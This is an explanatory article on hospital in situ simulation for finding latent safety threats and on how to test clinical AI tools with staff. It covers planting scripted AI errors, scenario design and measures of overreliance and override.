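| Programme summarised by AHRQ PSNet | 232 | 1,318 | 5.7 |

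Even this range is too narrow. Bentley and colleagues cite a trauma programme, TRUST, that found over 150 critical threats in 12 simulations, or more than 12 per simulation.

The number of threats a programme reports depends partly on how it counts and defines them, so these figures don't show that the Canadian department was fifteen times as dangerous as the London unit. The New York programme counted each distinct threat once, however often it appeared. Seven common problems, including trouble with the defibrillator and failure to assign roles, came up 116 times in all, which is more than the programme's total of 106 threats. If Bentley and colleagues had left out gaps in technical skill, their total would have fallen to 70, or slightly under one per simulation.

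The number of threats found also depends on how people look for them. In TRUST, human factors specialists, who study how people interact with equipment and surroundings, reviewed the videos. Many programmes rely instead on what people mention afterwards. *Using in Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 15 studies by Grace and O'Malley, found that 66% of them documented threats during the debriefing or discussion. Participants who are tired, or reluctant to criticise a colleague, will mention fewer threats.

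A falling count is just as ambiguous. The London unit's count peaked in 2012 and then fell every year. The repairs may have worked, but staff may also have learned the scenarios, or observers may have stopped recording familiar problems. A hospital can compare its counts from year to year only if it keeps the scenarios, observers and definitions much the same. Even then, the counts don't show whether the threats match those in real incidents.

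Published studies often leave out the details needed to judge their counts of threats. *The use of healthcare simulation to identify and address latent safety threats* (Lounsbury, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 studies from 2014 to 2024. A third of them didn't explain how they had identified threats, and 28 didn't clearly state how they had analysed them. Of the 49 that used the term "latent safety threat", only 31 defined it. Only 14 scored the risk of the threats they found, and nine of those used some form of failure mode and effect analysis.

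Lounsbury and colleagues also looked for systems theory, which explains harm by how people, tasks, equipment and organisation affect each other. Thirteen of the studies used it throughout, 29 used it in parts, and in 24 it was absent or unclear. These counts are based on what the papers reported, and the researchers may have used more theory than they described. Leaving it out can still matter in practice. If a team records only "nurse gave the wrong dose", it will probably arrange more training, when asking why might have shown that two similar vials were stored side by side.

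According to the review, 12 of the studies used PEARLS to identify threats, although it was not designed for that purpose. It helps people talk, but the threats they mention depend on what the facilitator asks. Bentley and colleagues used parts of a modified version, PEARLS for Systems Integration, which directs the discussion towards faults in the system.

### Which threats get fixed

Finding a threat is often easier than removing it. Weller and colleagues asked the clinicians who ran NetworkZ courses what had happened to each threat three months later. The hospitals had resolved 28% of the 278 threats from 20 courses.

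The hospitals resolved teamwork threats least often, fixing only 12% of them, compared with 48% of equipment threats and 42% of threats in the physical environment. After the researchers adjusted for hospital size and other factors, the odds of resolution were about ten times higher for equipment threats than for teamwork threats (95% confidence interval 3 to 29). Smaller hospitals resolved more of their threats.

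Hospitals were not detectably more likely to resolve threats with higher risk scores. They resolved 26% of the moderate risks, 30% of the high ones and 32% of the extreme ones, and no threat had scored low. The researchers had assigned the scores without involving local staff, so hospitals may not have used them. In interviews, clinicians said they acted on what they had the power to change. A nurse could reorganise a trolley but had little hope of persuading anaesthetists to adopt a different procedure. Several said problems with blood bank communication or the protocol for massive bleeding kept recurring because so many departments were involved.

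The true rate of repair may be lower than 28%. The researchers received follow-up reports from only 20 of 67 courses, and people who had fixed something may have been more likely to reply. If the other hospitals fixed nothing, the rate would be about 9% of all 885 threats. On the other hand, the rate may miss some improvements in teamwork, because it is harder to say when poor communication has been fixed than when a missing needle has been replaced. Some clinicians said that handovers and briefings had improved with repeated training.

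This helps to explain why Bentley and colleagues could report that they had "mitigated" all 106 of their threats. For many gaps in skill, that meant more teaching in later debriefings. The New York programme also had committees that could change hospital policy. Both results are believable, but only the New Zealand one measures how often hospitals considered a problem solved.

The Society for Simulation in Healthcare's 2026 guidance is meant to close this gap. *Position Statement* (Washock, Nimmo and colleagues), the companion document to the society's statement, sets out three levels of practice and shows how each would handle the same problem. Suppose a simulation reveals that a crash cart has no defibrillation pads. At the first level, a facilitator tells the nurse in charge, who replaces them. At the second, the facilitator records the fault in a shared log, and the unit manager adds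 pads to the daily checks. At the third, the hospital enters the fault in its main safety reporting system, ranks the risk, gives someone a deadline for fixing it and checks the carts on every unit.

The guidance recommends that hospitals retest at least the most serious threats after a repair. This is good advice, given what happened with the blood-loss protocol. But the guidance was written because no published standards could be found, and it is based on existing research, surveys of members and experience rather than on comparisons of hospitals at different levels. It describes the levels as adaptable rather than compulsory, and acknowledges that some recommended debriefing tools still lack full validation.

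### Scoring teamwork when one member is an AI

A list of threats can record that nobody took charge, but not how well the team worked overall. For that, trained observers watch the simulation or its video and rate specific behaviours. Three scales are well known:

- ANTS (Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills) rates an individual anaesthetist from 1 to 4 on 15 elements, grouped into task management, team working, situation awareness and decision-making.
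- OTAS (Observational Teamwork Assessment for Surgery) rates surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists as separate groups. Observers score communication, coordination, cooperation, leadership and monitoring from 0 to 6 at different stages of an operation.
- TEAM (Team Emergency Assessment Measure) rates a whole emergency team from 0 to 4 on 11 items covering leadership, teamwork and task management, and adds an overall mark out of 10.

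These scales work because observers can see and hear most of what makes teamwork between people good. When a leader gives an instruction and a nurse repeats it back, for example, an observer can score the exchange. But Shaikh and Eppich point out that researchers designed all three scales for interaction between humans. The scales don't measure whether staff trust an AI to the right degree, get useful information from it, or override it for good reasons.

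An AI might recommend a blood transfusion to two teams. Each leader reads out the recommendation, asks for objections, hears none and gives a clear order. Both teams could get full marks for communication, even if only one patient needs blood. A third team might also score well after calmly discussing a correct recommendation and rejecting it. To tell these teams apart, observers need a record of what the AI displayed and whether it was right.

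The scales could also miss information that nobody mentioned. Shaikh and Eppich cite research in which people working with an AI kept their exchanges short and focused on the task, without the fuller discussion typical of good human teams. If an AI has detected a falling blood count but only reports it when asked, a team that never asks may look efficient.

The old scales are still useful because the people in the room have to talk to each other. An evaluator can keep one of these scales and add separate measures for the AI, since a good score on the old scale alone is not evidence that the team handled the AI well.

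### Testing an AI tool for handovers

Two recent experiments show what simulation can reveal about AI tools, although neither took place on a working ward. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (Jalilian, Barra and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that listens while surgeons and anaesthetists hand a patient over to intensive care. It transcribes the conversation, fills in a 38-item checklist and flags anything the team didn't discuss.

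First, two clinicians read five scripted handovers aloud and checked the resulting notes. All five notes contained errors, 18 in total. Seven were wrong entries, five were omissions, three were correct information in the wrong place and three were unsuitable additions. In one note, the assistant wrote ephedrine when the clinician had said phenylephrine, a different drug that also raises blood pressure. In another, the clinician described blood loss only as "minimal", and the assistant added a figure of about 50 mL.

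Ten pairs of medical students and junior doctors then each did one handover with the assistant and one with a paper checklist. They reported similar workload and ease of use with both, but 20 people were too few to detect modest differences. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant made handovers more complete, because the participants followed their scripts closely and left little out with either method.

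The assistant made more transcription errors with the learners than with the clinicians who had read the scripts, probably because of the sound conditions. One learner with a foreign accent noticed that the assistant often got her medical terms wrong. Some participants said they spoke more formally because it was listening, which might have raised their scores on a conventional teamwork scale.

Learners rated their own ability to spot errors in the notes at 3.8 out of 5, but that rating doesn't measure how many they caught. The assistant also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model now, so its error rate is a poor guide to current products. The kinds of error are more informative, especially combined with the checklist. The software flags an item as missed only if its box is empty. If the AI invented an entry for something nobody had discussed, the box would be filled and no warning would appear.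 Jalilian and colleagues don't report this happening, but the design allows it, and a test could easily check for it.

### Advice that arrives after the decision

The second experiment concerned emergency treatment of badly injured children. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues gave 35 clinicians 12 online cases based on real patients. In each case, a recorded voice reported the injuries and examination findings for about a minute and a half while vital signs appeared on screen. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

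In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the information as it came in, and in a third group it also recommended for or against transfusion and surgery at the end of the recording. The researchers had scripted these recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong.

Clinicians were more likely to be right with the summary and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.8, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone made no clear difference. But in 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. When clinicians settled on an answer while the recording was still playing, they were right 64% of the time if a recommendation was due, compared with 55% or 56% in the other conditions. So the recommendations themselves probably don't explain all of the improvement.

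A model-only test would have scored all 408 recommendations, including the one-third that came too late to matter. This delay is a latent fault in the design rather than a mistake by the AI or the clinician. Showing the advice earlier might not solve the problem, since the AI would have less information and might be less accurate. Online cases also can't show how the delay would affect a real trauma team, where people talk at the same time and a nurse may already be fetching the blood.

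The clinicians also worried about overriding the AI. Some feared legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation the hospital had kept on record, and others thought colleagues might lose trust in them. A surgical trainee said junior doctors might be afraid to contradict the AI. These are predictions rather than observed behaviour, but an in situ simulation could test them by having the AI give a junior doctor bad advice in front of a senior one.

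### What an AI adds to the list of hazards

An in situ test of an AI tool can follow the same steps as the cardiac arrest programme, with a few changes. The tool should run on the ward's own screens and phones with a simulated patient's data, and the organisers should save everything it displays. Before the group discusses the AI in the debriefing, the organisers can ask each participant separately what they thought it was monitoring.

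Shaikh and Eppich recommend briefing participants beforehand on the AI's role and known limitations. This makes sense in training, but when a simulation is meant to find hazards, the briefing could hide the fact that staff don't know the limitations, which is one of the most important hazards to find. In these simulations, participants should get only the information that the hospital normally gives its staff.

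The table lists some latent threats that an AI could add. "Observed" means researchers saw the problem in a simulation, though not necessarily harm to a patient.

| Latent threat | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The AI puts wrong details into a record that the next team will use | Errors observed; effect on the next team is conjecture | Jalilian and colleagues |
| Speech recognition works less well with some accents or in difficult sound conditions | Observed on a small scale, with one learner reporting the accent problem | Jalilian and colleagues |
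| Advice appears after people have decided | Observed in timed online cases | Mastrianni and colleagues |
| People speak differently because the AI is recording them | Reported by learners | Jalilian and colleagues |
| Staff are afraid to override the AI because of colleagues or the law | Conjecture, based on clinicians' worries | Mastrianni and colleagues |
| An invented entry hides something the team forgot to discuss | Conjecture | Design of the handover assistant |
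| Team members have different ideas of what the AI is checking | Conjecture | Concern raised by Shaikh and Eppich |
| Alerts go to a screen or phone that nobody is watching | Conjecture | Comparison with other equipment faults |
| The AI stops working and staff have no practised alternative | Conjecture | Comparison with other equipment faults |

Hospitals may find many of these threats as hard to fix as teamwork problems, even though they look like equipment problems. A ward can restock a needle kit in minutes, but it may need the vendor, the IT department and every other ward that uses the product to agree before it can change when an AI gives its advice. The New Zealand results suggest that such a threat could easily remain after everyone agrees it is serious. The organisers should therefore find out before the first simulation who can change the software's settings and who can switch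 it off.

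## Writing scenarios and planting AI errors

An AI tool may make no serious mistakes in a dozen simulated emergencies, so organisers who want to see how staff respond to a mistake usually have to plant one. How they plant it can change the result in several ways.

### Real AI or scripted advice

A real AI makes realistic mistakes, but testers can't control when it makes them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI that their employer, the pet healthcare company Mars, was considering for routine use. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI was right on 94% of these 1,320 yes-or-no questions, so the test included about 80 real errors. But the researchers had favoured X-rays on which experts disagreed, to make the task harder, and on such images it is hard to be sure that the AI was wrong.

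Many experimenters therefore write the output themselves and present it as the work of an AI. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, call this "Wizard of Oz" decision support. They prepared a correct and an incorrect set of findings for each of nine chest X-ray cases, so the same X-ray could appear with correct advice for one medical student and incorrect advice for another. Scripting also let Festor and colleagues give every doctor advice in the same standard form. But a script contains only the mistakes researchers can imagine, and the product may make different ones.

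A fixed script doesn't work for a chatbot, because users ask follow-up questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a live language model, GPT-4.5, and told it which answer to argue for. This controls the error but not the wording, and the model had trouble defending some wrong answers coherently.

If the product already exists, replaying its mistakes is usually the best compromise. Testers can run it on a large set of cases, pick out the serious errors and show the saved output to every participant. This lets them control the timing and wording without guessing how the product fails. Scripts are more useful for products still in design and for failures too rare to turn up in a sample.

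### Which errors to plant

Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid, vasopressor or both. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often doctors would stop bad advice, presumably because extreme doses are easy to spot. If a planted error is instead too subtle for anyone to catch, following the advice would not count as overreliance, because the user couldn't have done better alone.

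*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial led from Lahore, Pakistan, aimed between these extremes. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations on three cases contained deliberate errors. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the errors would be "subtle yet clinically significant" and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

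Testers can also vary the size of the error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41. A test that includes small, medium and large errors can show roughly how large an error must be before people notice it.

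The direction of an error matters because the harms differ. In the breast-imaging cases, an estimate that was too low could lead to a missed cancer, while one that was too high could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If testers combine both kinds of error in one score, users who catch nearly all the false alarms may look safe even though they miss cancers.

Testers also need to include cases where the AI fails to give a warning it should. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students used a simulated prescribing system that could raise false alerts or fail to warn of real prescribing errors. The researchers counted accepting a false alert as a commission error and failing to detect a prescribing error as an omission error. A missing warning can mislead people only if they expect one, so participants should first see the system give a few correct warnings.

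Researchers can also plant errors in the AI's explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, doctors saw the AI's recommended insulin dose beside a false explanation. The researchers had shuffled the listed patient details and their contributions to the dose, and experts had checked that the result didn't happen to fit a rare but plausible case. This kind of error can show whether doctors read explanations critically or are merely reassured to see one.

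### Showing that an error is an error

In many tasks, competent people disagree about the right answer. Fogliato and colleagues relied on 10 to 13 expert radiologists per X-ray and counted a finding as present if at least half had reported it. If seven of 13 experts saw a finding and the AI didn't, the AI counted as wrong even though six experts agreed with it.

Sepsis is harder still because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Doctors in the Imperial simulation chose widely different doses when given the same information. Festor and colleagues therefore designed the unsafe recommendations so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate. An independent panel of intensive care specialists validated the recommendations. Festor and colleagues advise other researchers to use expert panels, legal documents that describe which decisions could make a user liable, or both.

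A panel can establish that advice falls outside accepted practice, but not that it would harm the patient. Festor and colleagues accept that an AI meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend treatment that most doctors would not choose. Extreme doses are more clearly harmful than moderately unusual ones, so the errors that are easiest to validate are often also the easiest to spot.

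Panels are often small. Lyell and colleagues had one radiologist validate their cases, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues relied on two radiologists who had also planned the cases. If 30% of specialists would accept a supposedly wrong recommendation, two independent reviewers would still both reject it 49% of the time. With eight reviewers, the chance that all reject it falls to about 6%.

Reviewers should work separately, and each should write down an acceptable range of treatment before seeing any AI output. They should then judge the safe and unsafe versions without knowing which is which. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a physician checked both the recommendations meant to be right and those meant to be wrong. If a recommendation meant to be right is flawed, a doctor who sensibly overrides it will seem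 to be underrelying on the AI. Doctors in the Imperial simulation stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, but it is hard to tell how many of those decisions were mistakes because there was no agreed best dose.

### How often the AI should be wrong

Three experiments show how much designs differ. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes the order was otherwise random.

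| | Festor and colleagues | Lahore trial | Dratsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 12 of 40, after 10 correct |
| Share of all cases | 33% | 50% | 24% |
| First case | Always right | Wrong for about half the doctors given errors | Always right |
| Average number of right recommendations before the first error | 2 | 0.75 | 12 |

Researchers plant this many errors because participants' time is scarce. The 38 doctors in the Imperial simulation completed 228 cases, 76 of them with unsafe advice. If the AI had been wrong 2% of the time, only four or five cases would have included unsafe advice. The drawback is that the AI is wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out about the mammography experiment.

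The ten correct suggestions at the start of that experiment were meant to make the AI credible. Festor and colleagues also made the first case safe, partly to establish some trust. Jones and colleagues tested whether a good start has this effect. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it argued against every student's answer.

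When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser changed their minds in the fifth conversation 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser with a good record was no more likely to change their minds than one with a bad record. Across the experiments, reliance was high at the start and fell mainly when people saw evidence of mistakes.

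An opening run of good suggestions may therefore preserve the trust people already have more than it builds new trust. But the students got only about half of the two-choice questions right on their own, so they had little basis for judging the adviser. Radiologists can compare an AI's suggestions with what they see in the image, so ten good suggestions might impress them even without feedback.

Opening the test with a run of correct advice makes sense if it is about staff who have used a tool for months, because they have seen it be right many times, but not if it is about the first day with a new tool. In either case, testers should report responses to the first planted error separately, because people who notice it may be suspicious of everything afterwards.

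Participants may also never see a planted error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in the Lahore trial consulted ChatGPT, which was optional. Testers should record who opened the AI's advice so that they don't count doctors who never saw an error as having resisted it.

### What to tell participants

Lyell and colleagues told students that the AI had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check it. Jones and colleagues warned that the adviser "may not always be correct". Such warnings are honest, but they may make participants more careful than ordinary users.

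In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the accuracy figure and the ratings, we can't tell whether the accuracy figure alone would have helped. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives some reason to doubt it, because in one of its experiments an incorrect AI classification of patients misled most physicians regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

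As in simulations meant to find hazards, participants should get only the introduction that real users will get. For the experiment in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the vendor provided training meant to match that given in a clinic. Readers watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the correct answer.

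Planting errors requires some deception, because people who know which advice is fake will not respond to it normally. Researchers can still ask permission to deceive, as Jones and colleagues did with a consent form that said the experiment involved some deception and that a full explanation would follow. This warning is fairer to participants but also encourages them to look for a trick. Students whose adviser had been wrong in all of the first four conversations rated the idea that someone had told the adviser to argue for wrong answers at 5.9 out of 7 on average. Testers should ask about such suspicions before they reveal the truth.

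Public registration can also reveal the planted errors to participants. The AEA RCT Registry entry for the Lahore trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was published before the trial began and openly mentioned deliberately flawed advice. Only the number of flawed cases was in a field marked as hidden. A doctor who looked up the trial would have known to expect errors. Registries can reduce this risk by letting researchers hide details until the trial ends.

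The debriefing has to correct any false beliefs the experiment gave participants. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, participants read false medical claims, including some about treating high blood pressure. Immediately after the last measurement, they saw which claims were false and why. Clinicians need the same explanation before they next treat patients. They also need to know if the errors were scripted, or they may unfairly distrust a real product.

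### Before and after advice, or separate groups

When competent people start from different positions, it helps to ask each person for an answer before and after the advice, as in the Imperial simulation, so that researchers can compare the two.

However, recording a first answer can change how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues showed 11 radiologists the AI's findings together with the X-ray, while another eight had to record their own findings first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

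Recording an answer before seeing the AI's output seemed to reduce agreement with both good and bad advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, radiologists who answered first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw its output immediately. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. These differences are small and come from only 19 people. People probably stick with their first answer because reconsidering it takes effort and they dislike reversing themselves.

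People don't always keep their first answer. In the Imperial simulation, doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice, perhaps because adjusting a dose is easier than withdrawing a diagnosis. A before-and-after test may still underestimate how much people rely on the advice if the product shows it immediately.

Separate groups avoid this problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 24 physicians worked without AI while three other groups, of 24, 30 and 23, received different forms of advice. The Lahore trial had no unaided group, so it can show that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with unmodified advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. Differences between people make results from separate groups noisier, so testers need more participants.

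A third possibility is to give each person right advice on some cases and wrong advice on others. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made two versions of their questionnaire and gave each trainee only one. Cases with a correct estimate in one version had a wrong estimate in the other, so nobody saw the same case twice and a difficult case couldn't make wrong advice look worse than it was. Lyell and colleagues gave each student three cases with right advice, three with wrong advice and three with none. This is usually the best use of participants' time when cases are short, although noticing one error can still make them wary in later cases.

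### Reporting the AI's good and bad cases separately

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses "joint activity" to mean that more than one person or machine contributes to a task. In Joint Activity Testing, testers choose cases according to how well the AI performs on them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by the method's developers, says testers should include cases where the AI performs well, cases where it is mediocre and cases where it performs poorly, and report each kind separately.

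In the essay's main example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated from 1 to 10 how worried they were about each patient. They performed well if they worried more about the patients who were heading for an emergency. Participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's data, or with both. The testers compared performance with and without AI at different levels of AI accuracy.

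The invented figures below show why an overall average isn't enough.

| AI performance | Share of cases | Errors by people alone | Errors by people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 10% | 6% |
| Mediocre | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Poor | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| All cases | 100% | 10% | 7.8% |

The AI reduces errors by about a fifth on average, but where it performs poorly, people make seven times as many errors as they would alone. If each of those errors does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, total harm rises by nearly three-quarters even though there are fewer errors.

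The shares in the second column must come from another source, usually a large model-only test, because testers deliberately include more poor cases than users would meet. The developers say their method takes considerable planning and expertise. They also warn against simply patching each failure the test reveals, since no test finds every failure and a patch may introduce new ones. They prefer to use the results to help people recognise and recover from AI mistakes.

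### A worked scenario sheet

The invented case below concerns diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Doctors normally treat it with fluids and insulin, but insulin also moves potassium from the blood into cells. This patient's potassium is already so low that a further fall could stop her heart. The unsafe advice would suit most patients with the condition, so it looks plausible, but a doctor who reads the blood results can catch it.

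| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Patient | Woman of 34 with type 1 diabetes, 70 kg, vomiting for three days. Glucose 28 mmol/L, blood pH 7.12, potassium 2.9 mmol/L. Fluids are already running. |
| Setting | Emergency department bay with a mannequin, working monitor, printed blood results and AI screen. An actor plays the nurse, gives any result the doctor asks for and offers no opinion on treatment. |
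| Safe AI output | "Continue fluids. Replace potassium now with heart monitoring. Start insulin once potassium reaches 3.5 mmol/L." |
| Unsafe AI output | "Continue fluids. Start insulin now at 7 units per hour. Recheck potassium in two hours." The layout and stated confidence match the safe version. |
| Validation | Eight specialists separately write a plan, then judge both outputs without knowing which is meant to be unsafe. Use the case only if all eight accept the safe output and reject the unsafe one. |
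| Comparison | Randomly give each doctor the safe output, the unsafe output or no advice. Ask a random half of each group for a plan before the advice would appear. |
| Position | Never the first case, so that every doctor has already seen the AI give sound advice. |
| Briefing | The hospital's normal introduction to the tool. The consent form says that the researchers will explain some details only afterwards. |
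| Expected response | Hold insulin, replace potassium and monitor the heart. Repeating the blood test or calling a senior doctor is also acceptable if insulin waits. |
| Unsafe response | Ordering insulin before correcting the potassium. |
| Stopping rules | End the scene when the doctor confirms the orders, or after ten minutes. Stop at once if the doctor is distressed or asks to stop, or if a real patient needs the room or staff. Pause the whole experiment if new guidance changes the right answer or many participants guess that the error was planted. |
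| Data to record | What the screen showed and when; any first plan; final orders and their timing; whether the doctor checked the potassium; requests for help; confidence from 1 to 10; whether the doctor would stop the AI's plan if it were about to start automatically; any suspicion about the advice. |
| Debriefing | On the same day, before any clinical work: reveal the script, explain the potassium problem, and ask the doctor not to tell colleagues until the experiment ends. |

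The organisers should first try the case with a few doctors who won't take part in the experiment. Festor and colleagues estimated from dry runs that each case would take seven minutes, so they chose six cases for a 45-minute session. Here, a dry run would also show whether the potassium result is too easy to overlook on the printout, and whether doctors believe the advice came from an AI.

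## Measuring overreliance, missed errors and overrides

On the scenario sheet for the patient with low potassium, the experimenters record the doctor's first plan, the AI's advice and the doctor's final orders. Each of these can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Label based only on the advice and final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
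| Right | Wrong | Wrong | **Overreliance** | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | **Justified override** | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | **Underreliance** | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | **Justified acceptance** | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correction without the AI's help | Appropriate reliance |
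| Right | Right | Wrong | Unexplained change | Underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement | Appropriate reliance |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its measures on the first four outcomes, though it uses different names for some of them. It leaves out the other four, in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

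The simpler labels in the last column can give very different results. Suppose 100 doctors receive wrong advice about a patient. Sixty of them had the right answer at first, and 15 of these switch to the AI's answer. The other 40 had already made the same mistake as the AI and keep their answer. By the simpler labels, 55% of the doctors overrelied on the AI. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, the rate is 25%, because the AI misled 15 of the 60 doctors who started with the right answer.

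*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simpler labels, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third scheme, which names all eight outcomes and labels a justified acceptance "beneficial over-reliance". Anyone comparing overreliance rates across experiments therefore has to check the definitions first.

The table works best for questions with two possible answers. When there are many possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI can give different wrong ones. If the doctor then switches to the AI's, the AI has clearly influenced the decision, but none of the first four outcomes covers this. Advice can also be partly right. The unsafe output in the potassium scenario is right about fluids but wrong about insulin, so the experimenters should score each order separately.

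### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the first four outcomes into two rates:

relative AI reliance = justified acceptances / (justified acceptances + underreliance)

relative self-reliance = justified overrides / (justified overrides + overreliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often people accept right advice after starting with a wrong answer. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

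Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are hard to interpret separately, because someone who never changes an answer has perfect relative self-reliance and no relative AI reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing advice that was wrong half the time. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%.

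In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 28.1% of the time, and a wrong answer for the AI's right one 29.6% of the time. So they could hardly tell good advice from bad, and were mostly reluctant to change their answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the high relative self-reliance (71.9%, the rate at which people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong) as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its decision, people switched 38.9% of the time when it was right and 30.5% when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations helped a little, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05).

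A single score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can hide overreliance. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore came from people accepting more of the right advice, which would do little to reassure a hospital worried about dangerous errors.

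*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. It points to a contradiction in earlier experiments. When a team does worse than the AI alone, people seem to rely on the AI too little. But researchers who look at individual cases often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

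One way to measure reliance is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and to measure two losses separately, one from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and one from following it in the wrong cases. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 routine questions but only 12 of the 40 unusual ones, so the doctor is right on the other 28 unusual ones. An ideal decision-maker who can recognise unusual cases would follow the AI only on the routine questions and get 82 right.

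One doctor follows the AI 60 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but chooses those cases at random and gets about 53 right. The whole loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Another doctor recognises the unusual cases but gets only 66 right because they rely on the AI too little, following it on only 40 of the routine cases. Encouraging more trust would help the second doctor, while the first needs help recognising unusual cases.

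### How far people move towards a recommended dose

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first chooses 100 mL of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 200 and the doctor settles on 150, the weight given to the advice is 50/100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it fully.

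The formula fails when the advice is too close to the first answer. Suppose the AI recommends 102 mL instead of 200, and the doctor rereads the chart and changes the dose from 100 mL to 110. The weight is 10/2, or 5, although the doctor may have paid no attention to the AI. If the AI recommends exactly 100 mL, the formula divides by zero. A few such cases can distort an average, so researchers should set a minimum gap in advance, leave out cases below it and report how many they left out.

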